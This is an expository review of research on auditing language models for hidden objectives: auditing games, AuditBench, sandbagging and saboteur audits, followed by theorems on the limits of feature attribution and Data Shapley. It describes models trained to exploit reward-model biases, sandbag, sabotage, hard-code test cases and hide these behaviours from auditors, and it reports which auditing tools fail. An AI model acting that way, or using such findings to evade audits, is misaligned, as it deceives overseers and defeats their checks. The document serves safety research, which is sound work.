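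### A model trained to exploit its own grading

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditing tools at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They ran an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators who don't know the behaviour try to find it.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model has a bias, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, the language model can exploit it instead of being helpful.

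Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model trained in two stages. It first read invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

They held back the other five biases to check what the model had learned. A model that exploits a bias it has only read about is probably trying to get high scores from reward models in general, not just repeating 47 habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Their model acted on the held-back biases when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not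 when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. The way researchers plant a flaw can therefore affect whether it amounts to an objective.

Four teams investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. Only the first three found the objective. The comparison shows that access mattered, but not which kind, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data.

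SAEs helped auditors, mostly by leading them to the incriminating documents. UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* explains that auditors found features that were active when the model exploited a bias, then looked for training documents that activated the same features. This sometimes worked where semantic search, which finds text by meaning, had failed. In other cases, semantic search gave similar results without access to the model's internals.

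Auditors also tried a black-box method. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal its hidden behaviour when it spoke as the assistant, so auditors had it write the user's next message instead. In the original model, about 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When auditors asked the model to complete a third-person description of the assistant, the rate was 11.4%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the Llama replication after that model had been trained not to confess, so the success of even these simple methods depends on how thoroughly the testers trained the model to hide its behaviour.

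### Replacing the human auditors

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to measure how much a particular tool helps. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can restart from the same state any number of times. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

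Repeatable audits let researchers examine the role of SAEs more closely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. They suspect that the first SAE was partly a complicated way to search the training data. Such a search is still useful to a company auditing its own model, if the company has kept the data and the cause of the fault is in it. If so, however, the agents' success is weaker evidence that SAEs can reveal a model's objective.

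Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rerun of the game with a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no access to the training data and used interpretability tools trained only on generic text. The auditor identified the objective in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool, which describes activations in words, and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

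A win rate of 12–15% is low, but finding the objective without the training data is what an outside auditor would need to do. Two details make the result less impressive. The researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work on this model had located the relevant feature. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, since the old rules had undervalued it, but it means the new scores can't be compared with those from 2025.

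Auditing agents sometimes did worse when they had more data to search. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. The agents with access to both treated later training as the likely source of the fault and ran most of their searches on that data.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

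Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. All the main results use Llama 3.3 70B in the role of PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company.

Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user in almost every answer. Others depend on the context. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. A third model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that handles only the test cases and presents it as a full solution.

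The researchers trained the behaviours into the models in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model imitates 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model is trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Although the documents only describe the behaviour, the model adopts it when told that it is PRISM-4. An automated check with 50 scenarios per model confirmed that all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

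At this stage, many of the models too readily revealed their hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts in response to about 9%. To reduce this, the researchers used an automated attacker to elicit confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the milder form of this training, teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the stronger form, also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% for models trained on documents and about 1% for those trained on transcripts.

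The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It has an ordinary chat interface, either alone or with one of 12 additional tools, which makes 13 configurations. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a separate model judges any of them correct. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every audited model, for 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in total.

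Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's message, as in the earlier game. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each of these also has a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. The last black-box tool is Petri, an automated auditor that holds about 318 conversations with each model before the investigation. The investigator can then read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations.

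The five white-box tools include an SAE and the logit lens, which shows the words the model would predict from an intermediate layer. A third is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other two use steering, adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector pushes the model towards honesty and the other towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces.

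### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. The three scaffolded tools performed best overall, ahead of every white-box tool. Honesty steering did the most harm, eliminating more than a third of the successes when added to a chat interface that worked reasonably well.

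With Petri, the investigator did better on some behaviours and worse on others than with chat alone, which Petri's average does not show. It found the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri and 17 with chat alone, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, so they are a poor match for many of these behaviours.

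The target's training affected success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest targets, which had learned their hidden behaviours from documents and had milder training against confessing them. It was 22.2% on the hardest targets, which had learned from transcripts and had stronger training against confessing. On these hardest targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The white-box tools showed the same pattern.

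| Behaviour learned from | Training against confessions | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Transcripts | SFT | About 34% for both |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Someone who tested tools only on the first kind of model would have concluded that looking inside a model helps. Tuning may also explain part of the positive result. The researchers developed their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the SFT training, and chose settings such as the steering strength that worked best on those 12.

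Scaffolded text completion has a similar limitation. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, but it helped much less on models trained on transcripts. This makes sense because a model recently trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 tends to produce something similar when it continues raw text. User sampling can expose training data in the same way. The models that praise Anthropic researchers were trained on conversations with such researchers, and when they generated the user's part, they produced fictional users who worked at Anthropic. Investigators then checked how the models treated users from other companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits on one SFT-trained version and 14 of 16 on the other.

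As in the game with the invented Oxford paper, the best tools often worked by recovering traces of the material used to plant the flaw. A flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training may leave no such traces.

The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning, which should have put black-box tools at a disadvantage. One LessWrong commenter on *AuditBench* was surprised that white-box tools still mostly failed to outperform black-box ones, and considered this significant evidence against using white-box tools for audits. Another replied that the result is much stronger evidence against current methods than against the whole idea of reading a model's internals. The reply seems right, because five tools are a small sample of what is possible, and the tool that describes activations in words was not among them. But the result is still discouraging, because researchers had already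 put considerable work into several of the five.

### Good evidence that investigators don't use

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed two quicker tests that involve no investigation. In one, they run the tool on fixed prompts, give all its output to Haiku 4.5 at once, and ask for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, they tell a stronger model what the behaviour is and ask whether each piece of output points to it. A tool passes this second test for a given audited model if at least 10% of its outputs point to the behaviour.

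Tools that did well on these quick tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. The second test is especially easy to pass because its judge already knows the answer, like someone checking a heatmap for a hospital tag they already suspect.

The researchers offer three explanations for the gap. One is that agents underuse good tools. Investigators with plain text completion never called it in two-thirds of their audits. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models, they succeeded in only about 15%. Investigators with prefilling often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

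The success of scaffolding supports this explanation, but scaffolding also lets the investigator probe more. A single call can return 100 responses, and tool output doesn't count towards the investigator's 25,000-token limit. An investigator with the plain tool has to write every prompt itself within that limit. Some of the improvement may come from seeing many more responses rather than from using the same tool more skilfully.

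The researchers also think that noisy tools distract agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation, which agents with chat alone rarely raised. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have. On the easiest targets, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

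The last explanation is that recognising a fault is harder than seeing evidence of it. On the model that writes code only for the test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features are a strong hint to anyone who already knows the fault, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for it. Investigators also misread evidence in plain text. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, they mistook this for flattery.

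SAEs did make a large difference for one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation but only when it discusses specific laws. When this model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessions, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE added. The SAE listed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Without the SAE, the investigator would rarely have considered this hypothesis.

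But the researchers selected this case from 672 comparisons between a tool and chat alone, and chance could produce a few differences of this size among so many. The model was also one of the 12 used to tune the tools. On average, SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of target. Other tools also did better in this case, with 14 successes for the activation oracle and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

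The gap weakens the case for approving a tool on the grounds that its output contains the right information. The EDS detector's success with heatmaps was the same kind of evidence. But the size of the gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. A stronger investigator might call text completion more often or recognise the hint about test cases. The ranking of tools could then change, because a stronger investigator would help most with tools whose output is informative but hard to interpret.

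The scoring also favours tools that suggest many possibilities. The investigator makes ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones, and every model in the benchmark has a planted fault. False alarms lower a tool's score only if they waste the investigator's time. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses, and the model might have no serious fault.

### Later tests and other auditing games

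AuditBench quickly became a standard test for new tools. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to report their own hidden behaviours. They make hundreds of variants of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these variants describe its own behaviour when asked. They attach this adapter to a new variant whose behaviour is unknown and ask it to describe that behaviour.

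With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point. The adapter's advantage is that it doesn't seem to work by reproducing training documents. Without an investigator, it gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

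Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on the Llama replication of the model that exploits reward models. Questioning the model revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it, but the model's answers never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Text descriptions of activations helped auditors find this underlying objective but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found, so an auditor might reasonably use both the adapter and the descriptions.

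The adapter is less reliable at reporting faults that were already in the base model. In two tests, it reported a behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had added the behaviour after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviour was present from the start. This matters because a company will often want to know about faults in the base model itself.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) sets a stricter test for the AuditBench investigator, using models with a hidden preference, for example for owls or Fanta. The investigator gets credit only if its final report names the exact preference, so "the model seems biased" counts as a failure. But it starts with the hint that there is some preference to find. Such a hint can make a test much easier, so success rates from different benchmarks are comparable only if the investigators start with the same amount of information.

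In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One human team examined ten models without knowing which were sandbagging. None of the ten detection methods, black-box or white-box, reliably identified the sandbagging models. SAEs and some other methods looked promising afterwards, but the researchers knew the answers by then, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have changed the outcome. With one team and ten models, they also couldn't estimate a detection rate for any method.

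Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to two sandbagging models from this game. It reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. It didn't identify the specific behaviour, and with a false-alarm rate of nearly one answer in six, a single report is weak evidence. But an auditor could use the difference to decide which models to examine more closely.

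Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a whole auditing procedure instead of a single tool in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who normally works on Anthropic's audits had two hours to tell them apart, using the results of about 2,100 automated conversations. He identified all five correctly and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

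The automated auditor alone had identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the auditor combined thousands of summaries into averages and an overall report. The benign models also misbehaved in various minor ways, so their averages looked similar to the saboteurs'. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

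As in AuditBench, evidence was lost, but here it happened at a later stage of the audit and a person could make up for the loss. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The result is reassuring about models that sabotage openly, but it doesn't show whether the same procedure would catch a model that had learned to conceal its sabotage.

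## Does satisfying the axioms make a tool useful?

In AuditBench, investigators often failed to use evidence that a tool had given them. An attribution method's output may not even contain the evidence. Two groups of researchers have proved that this can happen even when the method satisfies the axioms.

Both proofs treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test, who must answer a yes-or-no question using only the tool's scores. If two situations produce identical scores but have different right answers, no way of reading the scores can be reliable in both.

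### Same scores, different answers

The smallest example comes from data selection, which is choosing the training data that will produce the best model. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies Data Shapley, a method that treats pieces of training data as the players in Shapley's game. A group's value is usually the accuracy that a model trained only on that group reaches on a separate validation set. People compute each piece's Shapley value and keep the pieces with the highest values.

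Suppose three clients offer training data, and the validation set has equal numbers of examples from sources A, B and C. A model gets an example right if it has trained on data from the same source. In one case, client 1 has data from A, client 2 from B and client 3 from C. In the other, clients 1 and 2 each have the same data from both A and B, and client 3 has data from C.

| Clients whose data the model trains on | Accuracy with separate data | Accuracy with duplicate data |
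|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

With separate data, each client always adds 1/3, so each Shapley value is 1/3. With duplicate data, client 3 still always adds 1/3. Client 1 adds 2/3 in the half of the possible orders where it arrives before client 2, and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is also 1/3. Client 2's Shapley value is 1/3 for the same reason.

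Suppose a buyer can afford two clients and wants to know whether 1 and 3 are better than 1 and 2. With separate data they are not, because both pairs reach 2/3, but with duplicate data 1 and 3 reach 1 while 1 and 2 reach only 2/3. The buyer sees three scores of 1/3 in both cases. If they answer "yes" to these scores with probability $p$, they are right with probability $1 - p$ in the first case and $p$ in the second. Their average accuracy across the two cases is therefore 1/2 for any $p$, the same as a coin toss.

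Wang and colleagues prove that this is general. Write $\phi(v)$ for the list of Shapley values when groups have the values $v$, and $h(\phi)$ for the probability that a user who sees the list $\phi$ answers that group $S_2$ is better than group $S_1$. The true-negative and true-positive rates are the user's worst results over all the possibilities:

$$\mathrm{TrueNeg}(h) = \inf_{v:\,v(S_1) \ge v(S_2)} \big[1 - h(\phi(v))\big], \qquad \mathrm{TruePos}(h) = \inf_{v:\,v(S_1) < v(S_2)} h(\phi(v))$$

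By the theorem, $\mathrm{TrueNeg}(h) + \mathrm{TruePos}(h) \le 1$ for every $h$. For any list of scores and any two groups, some group values make "yes" correct and others make "no" correct.

This happens because the scores discard too much information. Twenty pieces of data form more than a million groups, each with its own accuracy, and Data Shapley reduces these accuracies to 20 numbers. The theorem fails for two pieces of data, because the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their individual accuracies. With three or more pieces, cases like the one above are possible.

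Changing the formula doesn't help much, because Wang and colleagues extend the result to other popular scores, including the drop in accuracy from removing one piece of the full dataset.

Shapley's axioms work well here for their intended purpose, which is dividing credit fairly. Clients 1 and 2 supply the same thing, so it seems fair that they split the credit. But a second copy is worthless to a buyer who already has the first, and the buyer can't tell from the split which client has the copy.

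### The theorem for feature attribution

Wang and colleagues adapted their argument from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which considers methods that satisfy Completeness and Linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. In that paper, a user wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input. The user might ask about recourse, meaning a change that a person could make to get a better decision. For example, would a slightly higher income raise a loan applicant's score? The user might also ask whether the output depends on a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag.

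The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that for any model, the class also contains models that behave differently near the input and compensate for the difference further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that the baseline is not confined to the neighbourhood the question is about. Under these assumptions, the user's true-negative and true-positive rates again add up to at most 1, however they interpret the scores.

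The proof can use very simple models, which add up a separate function of each feature, $F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For these models, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP both give feature $j$ the score

$$f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X$ is a random baseline input. The score depends on the function's value at the input and its average value at the baselines, but not on its slope at the input. One can therefore give $f_j$ any slope there and then adjust it further away until the average is what it was before. The score stays the same while the answer to the user's question changes.

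Three hypothetical models each take one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input.

| How the output changes as the feature increases | Attribution score | Effect of a slightly larger feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily at a slope of 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls at a slope of −1 | 1 | Output falls |
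| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | No effect |

With only one feature, Completeness alone requires a score of 1 in all three cases, so no complete method can tell these models apart.

Plain gradients fail Sensitivity(a) on a function with the same shape as the third model, because the gradient at the input is zero. But zero is the right answer for an applicant who wants to know whether a small change would help. Adopting Sensitivity(a) means deciding that attribution should explain the difference from the baseline. That may be a sensible choice, but it rules out a method that answers the applicant's question correctly.

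The plain gradient separates all three models, with values of 1, −1 and 0. As Bilodeau and colleagues show, it can answer questions about sufficiently small changes, whereas complete and linear methods can fail no matter how small the change is. How small is sufficient depends on the model. If the slope at the input is $g > 0$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, a step of size $t$ raises the output by at least

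$$gt - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2,$$

which is positive for any step smaller than $2g/\beta$. With $g = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the gradient gives the right direction for steps of up to 0.5. For a jagged model with $\beta = 1{,}000$, it does so only for steps of up to 0.001, which is probably too small to be of any use to the applicant.

A worst-case theorem would matter less if the bad cases were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result, in which a score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a simple class of models. A toy calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the output follows two straight segments of equal length between the baseline and the input, with random slopes that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The score takes the sign of the steeper segment, so it is wrong about the model's behaviour at the input when the slopes have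 opposite signs and the segment next to the input is less steep. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the error rate is 25%. With ten segments and normally distributed slopes, it is about 40%.

These figures show that integrated gradients can fail without a specially constructed model. Because a trained network isn't a random zigzag, the figures don't estimate how often the method misleads people in practice.

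### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues tested recourse and spurious-feature detection on eight datasets. They advise defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

For the loan applicant, this means trying several higher incomes and reading the model's scores. For a spurious feature, it means changing the feature at random and checking whether the output changes. If 5% of the possible changes affect the output, 60 random tries will miss them all about 5% of the time, and 100 tries will miss them all less than 1% of the time.

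Adebayo and colleagues ran much the same check to confirm that their classifiers relied on the planted tag. An engineer who suspects the tag and can edit the images could run this check instead of using a heatmap.

Direct queries are less helpful to someone who doesn't already suspect a particular feature. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has nearly 50 million pairs of pixels to test, and a tag covers many more than two pixels. An attribution method might still suggest what to query, and checking a false lead would take only a few runs of the model. The theorems don't rule out this use, but they don't guarantee that the suggestions will be any good.

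### How much does a user need to know about the model?

One reply is that these theorems allow almost any model or dataset, while real ones have structure. Wang and colleagues even allow groups of data to have negative values, which accuracies can't have, although their example with three clients uses ordinary accuracies. The reply is reasonable, but anyone making it needs to specify which kinds of structure are enough.

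Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study this by asking how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. The user knows that the model belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$ and sees its prediction for one input, which rules out the functions that would predict something else. An explanation may rule out more. It is informative if the functions that remain after the explanation are less flexible than those that remained after the prediction alone. The measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity,

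$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \big(s_1 g(z_1) + \dots + s_n g(z_n)\big)\Big],$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random inputs and each $s_i$ is a random label of −1 or 1. It measures how well the most suitable function in the class can fit labels that have no pattern.

By this measure, requiring an explanation to be faithful does not ensure that it is informative. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction depends on the model, is specific to the input and contains nothing false, but it rules out only functions that the prediction had already ruled out.

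| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded outputs | A function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| Plain gradient | A polynomial of any degree with bounded outputs | A polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

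For deep trees, the proof uses the fact that an input's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any labels at other points by isolating each point in a region too small to contain any of the inputs that share a value. The scores therefore don't restrict the model's answers at those points.

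The result holds even for a sum of deep trees with one tree per feature. SHAP is exactly right about such a model, because each feature's score is its tree's output minus that tree's average output. But a deep tree's output can jump anywhere, so you can't infer what the income tree does at an income of 30,001 from what it does at 30,000.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one input at a time is "doomed to fail". This may overstate the problem in practice, because every trained tree has a limited depth, which a developer can disclose. But even an informative explanation may not help anyone much, because any reduction in complexity, however slight, counts as informative.

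They suggest that developers disclose how simple or smooth the model is, or report a region around the input in which the explanation stays nearly the same. Reporting this region makes gradients informative even without a class-wide limit on how fast slopes change, as long as the slopes themselves are limited. Both disclosures give the user information about the model that the original scores did not include.

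These results also give no general reason to prefer gradients to SHAP. Take a linear model with a tiny, rapid ripple added to its output. The gradient at one input mostly reflects the ripple, and Günther and colleagues prove that this gradient is not informative. SHAP, which satisfies Completeness and Linearity, is more useful here because it compares averages of outputs, so a ripple of height at most $\varepsilon$ can shift a score by at most $2\varepsilon$.

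### A guarantee for one task

A small change in how people use a method is sometimes enough to provide a guarantee. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this isn't always safe, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every input in the data and still affect the output.

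Suppose a model uses two facts about an X-ray, whether it has a tag and whether it comes from hospital B. In the data, half of the X-rays have both properties and half have neither.

| Tag | Hospital B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | −0.5 |

The average output on real X-rays is 0.5. SHAP usually fills in an unknown feature as though it were independent of the known one. For a tagged X-ray from hospital B, knowing only the tag gives an average of 0.25, so revealing the tag first lowers the output by 0.25. Knowing only the hospital gives 0.75, so revealing the tag second raises it by 0.25. The tag's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. A similar calculation gives zero for X-rays with neither property. But removing the tag from a real tagged X-ray would lower the output from 1 to 0.5.

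Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores solves this problem, because every combination of tag and hospital then occurs. In this example, the tag's average absolute score becomes 0.125. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's scores are zero on all such combinations exactly when the output doesn't depend on that feature across them. They also prove that it is safe to discard a feature whose average absolute score is small. Their proof covers the scores Kernel SHAP computes, even if these are poor approximations of the true SHAP values.

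This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the user now sees scores for many inputs instead of one. The guarantee covers only discarding features. A feature may keep a high score because it matters for combinations that never occur in reality, so the method can keep features that could be discarded. Shuffling is also less suitable for images, where it would mix pixels from many different patients into one X-ray.

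Correlated features cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is different from satisfying the axiom of Completeness. Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on the tag and the other on the scanner's noise pattern. A faithful ranking must differ between the two classifiers, but a stable one must be the same for both. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to leave the two features unranked.

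An auditor can probably do without stability, since they want to know what one classifier does. But a doctor who wants to learn which features matter for the disease needs it, because otherwise the answer would depend on which training run they used.

### Passing one test and failing another

The usefulness of a tool such as Data Shapley can depend heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues prove that Data Shapley is optimal for separating clean data from corrupted data if replacing a corrupted example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, whatever else is in the training set. This is usually roughly true of mislabelled examples.

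For any group of other examples, a clean example adds at least as much to accuracy as a corrupted one, so its Shapley value is at least as high. Barring ties, clean examples therefore get the highest scores. They are also the best examples to keep, because swapping the corrupted examples in any other selection of the same size for clean ones never lowers accuracy.

However, the theorem applies only if the user keeps exactly as many examples as there are clean ones. With 500 clean examples and 100 mislabelled ones, the top 500 scores identify the best 500 examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the top 100 scores identify the best 100. None of the three clients had bad data, so the buyer had to choose among clean examples, which the theorem doesn't cover.

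Wang and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern. They planted flaws in known places by flipping the labels of some training examples. They trained logistic regression models on the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores and compared them with models trained on 50,000 random selections. When many labels were wrong, Data Shapley came close to the best random selection or beat it. When no labels were wrong, it was only slightly better than the average random selection, or worse.

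A researcher who tested Data Shapley only on mislabelled data would therefore have good evidence that it works, but someone who used it to pick the best part of a clean dataset could do no better than choosing at random. This is a problem for the task test as well as the axioms, because success at finding one kind of planted flaw did not carry over to a closely related task.

Wang and colleagues also identify a broader condition that makes Data Shapley optimal for selections of every size. The value of a group must have the form

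$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where each example $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is an increasing function. The examples can then have diminishing returns as a whole, but one example can't make another redundant. The duplicate clients break this condition. Client 2 alone is more accurate than client 3 alone, so client 2 would need the larger weight. But adding client 2 to client 1 is less useful than adding client 3, so client 3 would need the larger weight.

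Users can check approximately whether their own data satisfy the condition. Wang and colleagues made 200 versions of each dataset with 0–50% of the labels flipped, and fitted a function of this form to the measured accuracies. The better the fit, the closer Data Shapley's selection was to the best one found. When the fit was poor, the results varied widely. The check takes little extra computation, because it reuses accuracies that users must measure anyway to estimate the Shapley values. But Wang and colleagues are less sure that it works for comparing datasets from different fields.

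### Keeping the Shapley values and changing the question

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept the theorem but argue that accuracies in machine learning are far from arbitrary. They attribute the failures to summarising a training example's usefulness in a single number. Overall accuracy depends on many validation examples, and two training examples with the same score may help with different ones. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each validation example, where a group of training examples has value 1 if the model trained on it gets that validation example right and 0 otherwise.

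In the case of the three clients, it is enough to give each client one score per source.

| Client | Separate data: scores for A, B, C | Duplicate data: scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Every row still averages 1/3, but the two cases now look different. A buyer also needs a rule for combining the scores. Adding them up would bring back the original problem, because Linearity makes the average of the separate Shapley values equal to the Shapley value for overall accuracy. With duplicate data, clients 1 and 2 have combined scores of (1, 1, 0) and clients 1 and 3 have (1/2, 1/2, 1), which both add up to 2.

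NASH therefore gives less and less credit for further improvement on a validation example that the selected data already cover. It looks for the selection $M$ of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{v} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(u_v)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(u_v)$ is the Shapley value of training example $i$ for validation example $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit levels off. With $\lambda = 1$, and 1 added to each term to make the totals positive, clients 1 and 2 get 1.26 and clients 1 and 3 get 1.42. The buyer now makes the right choice. With separate data, both pairs get 1.26, which is also correct.

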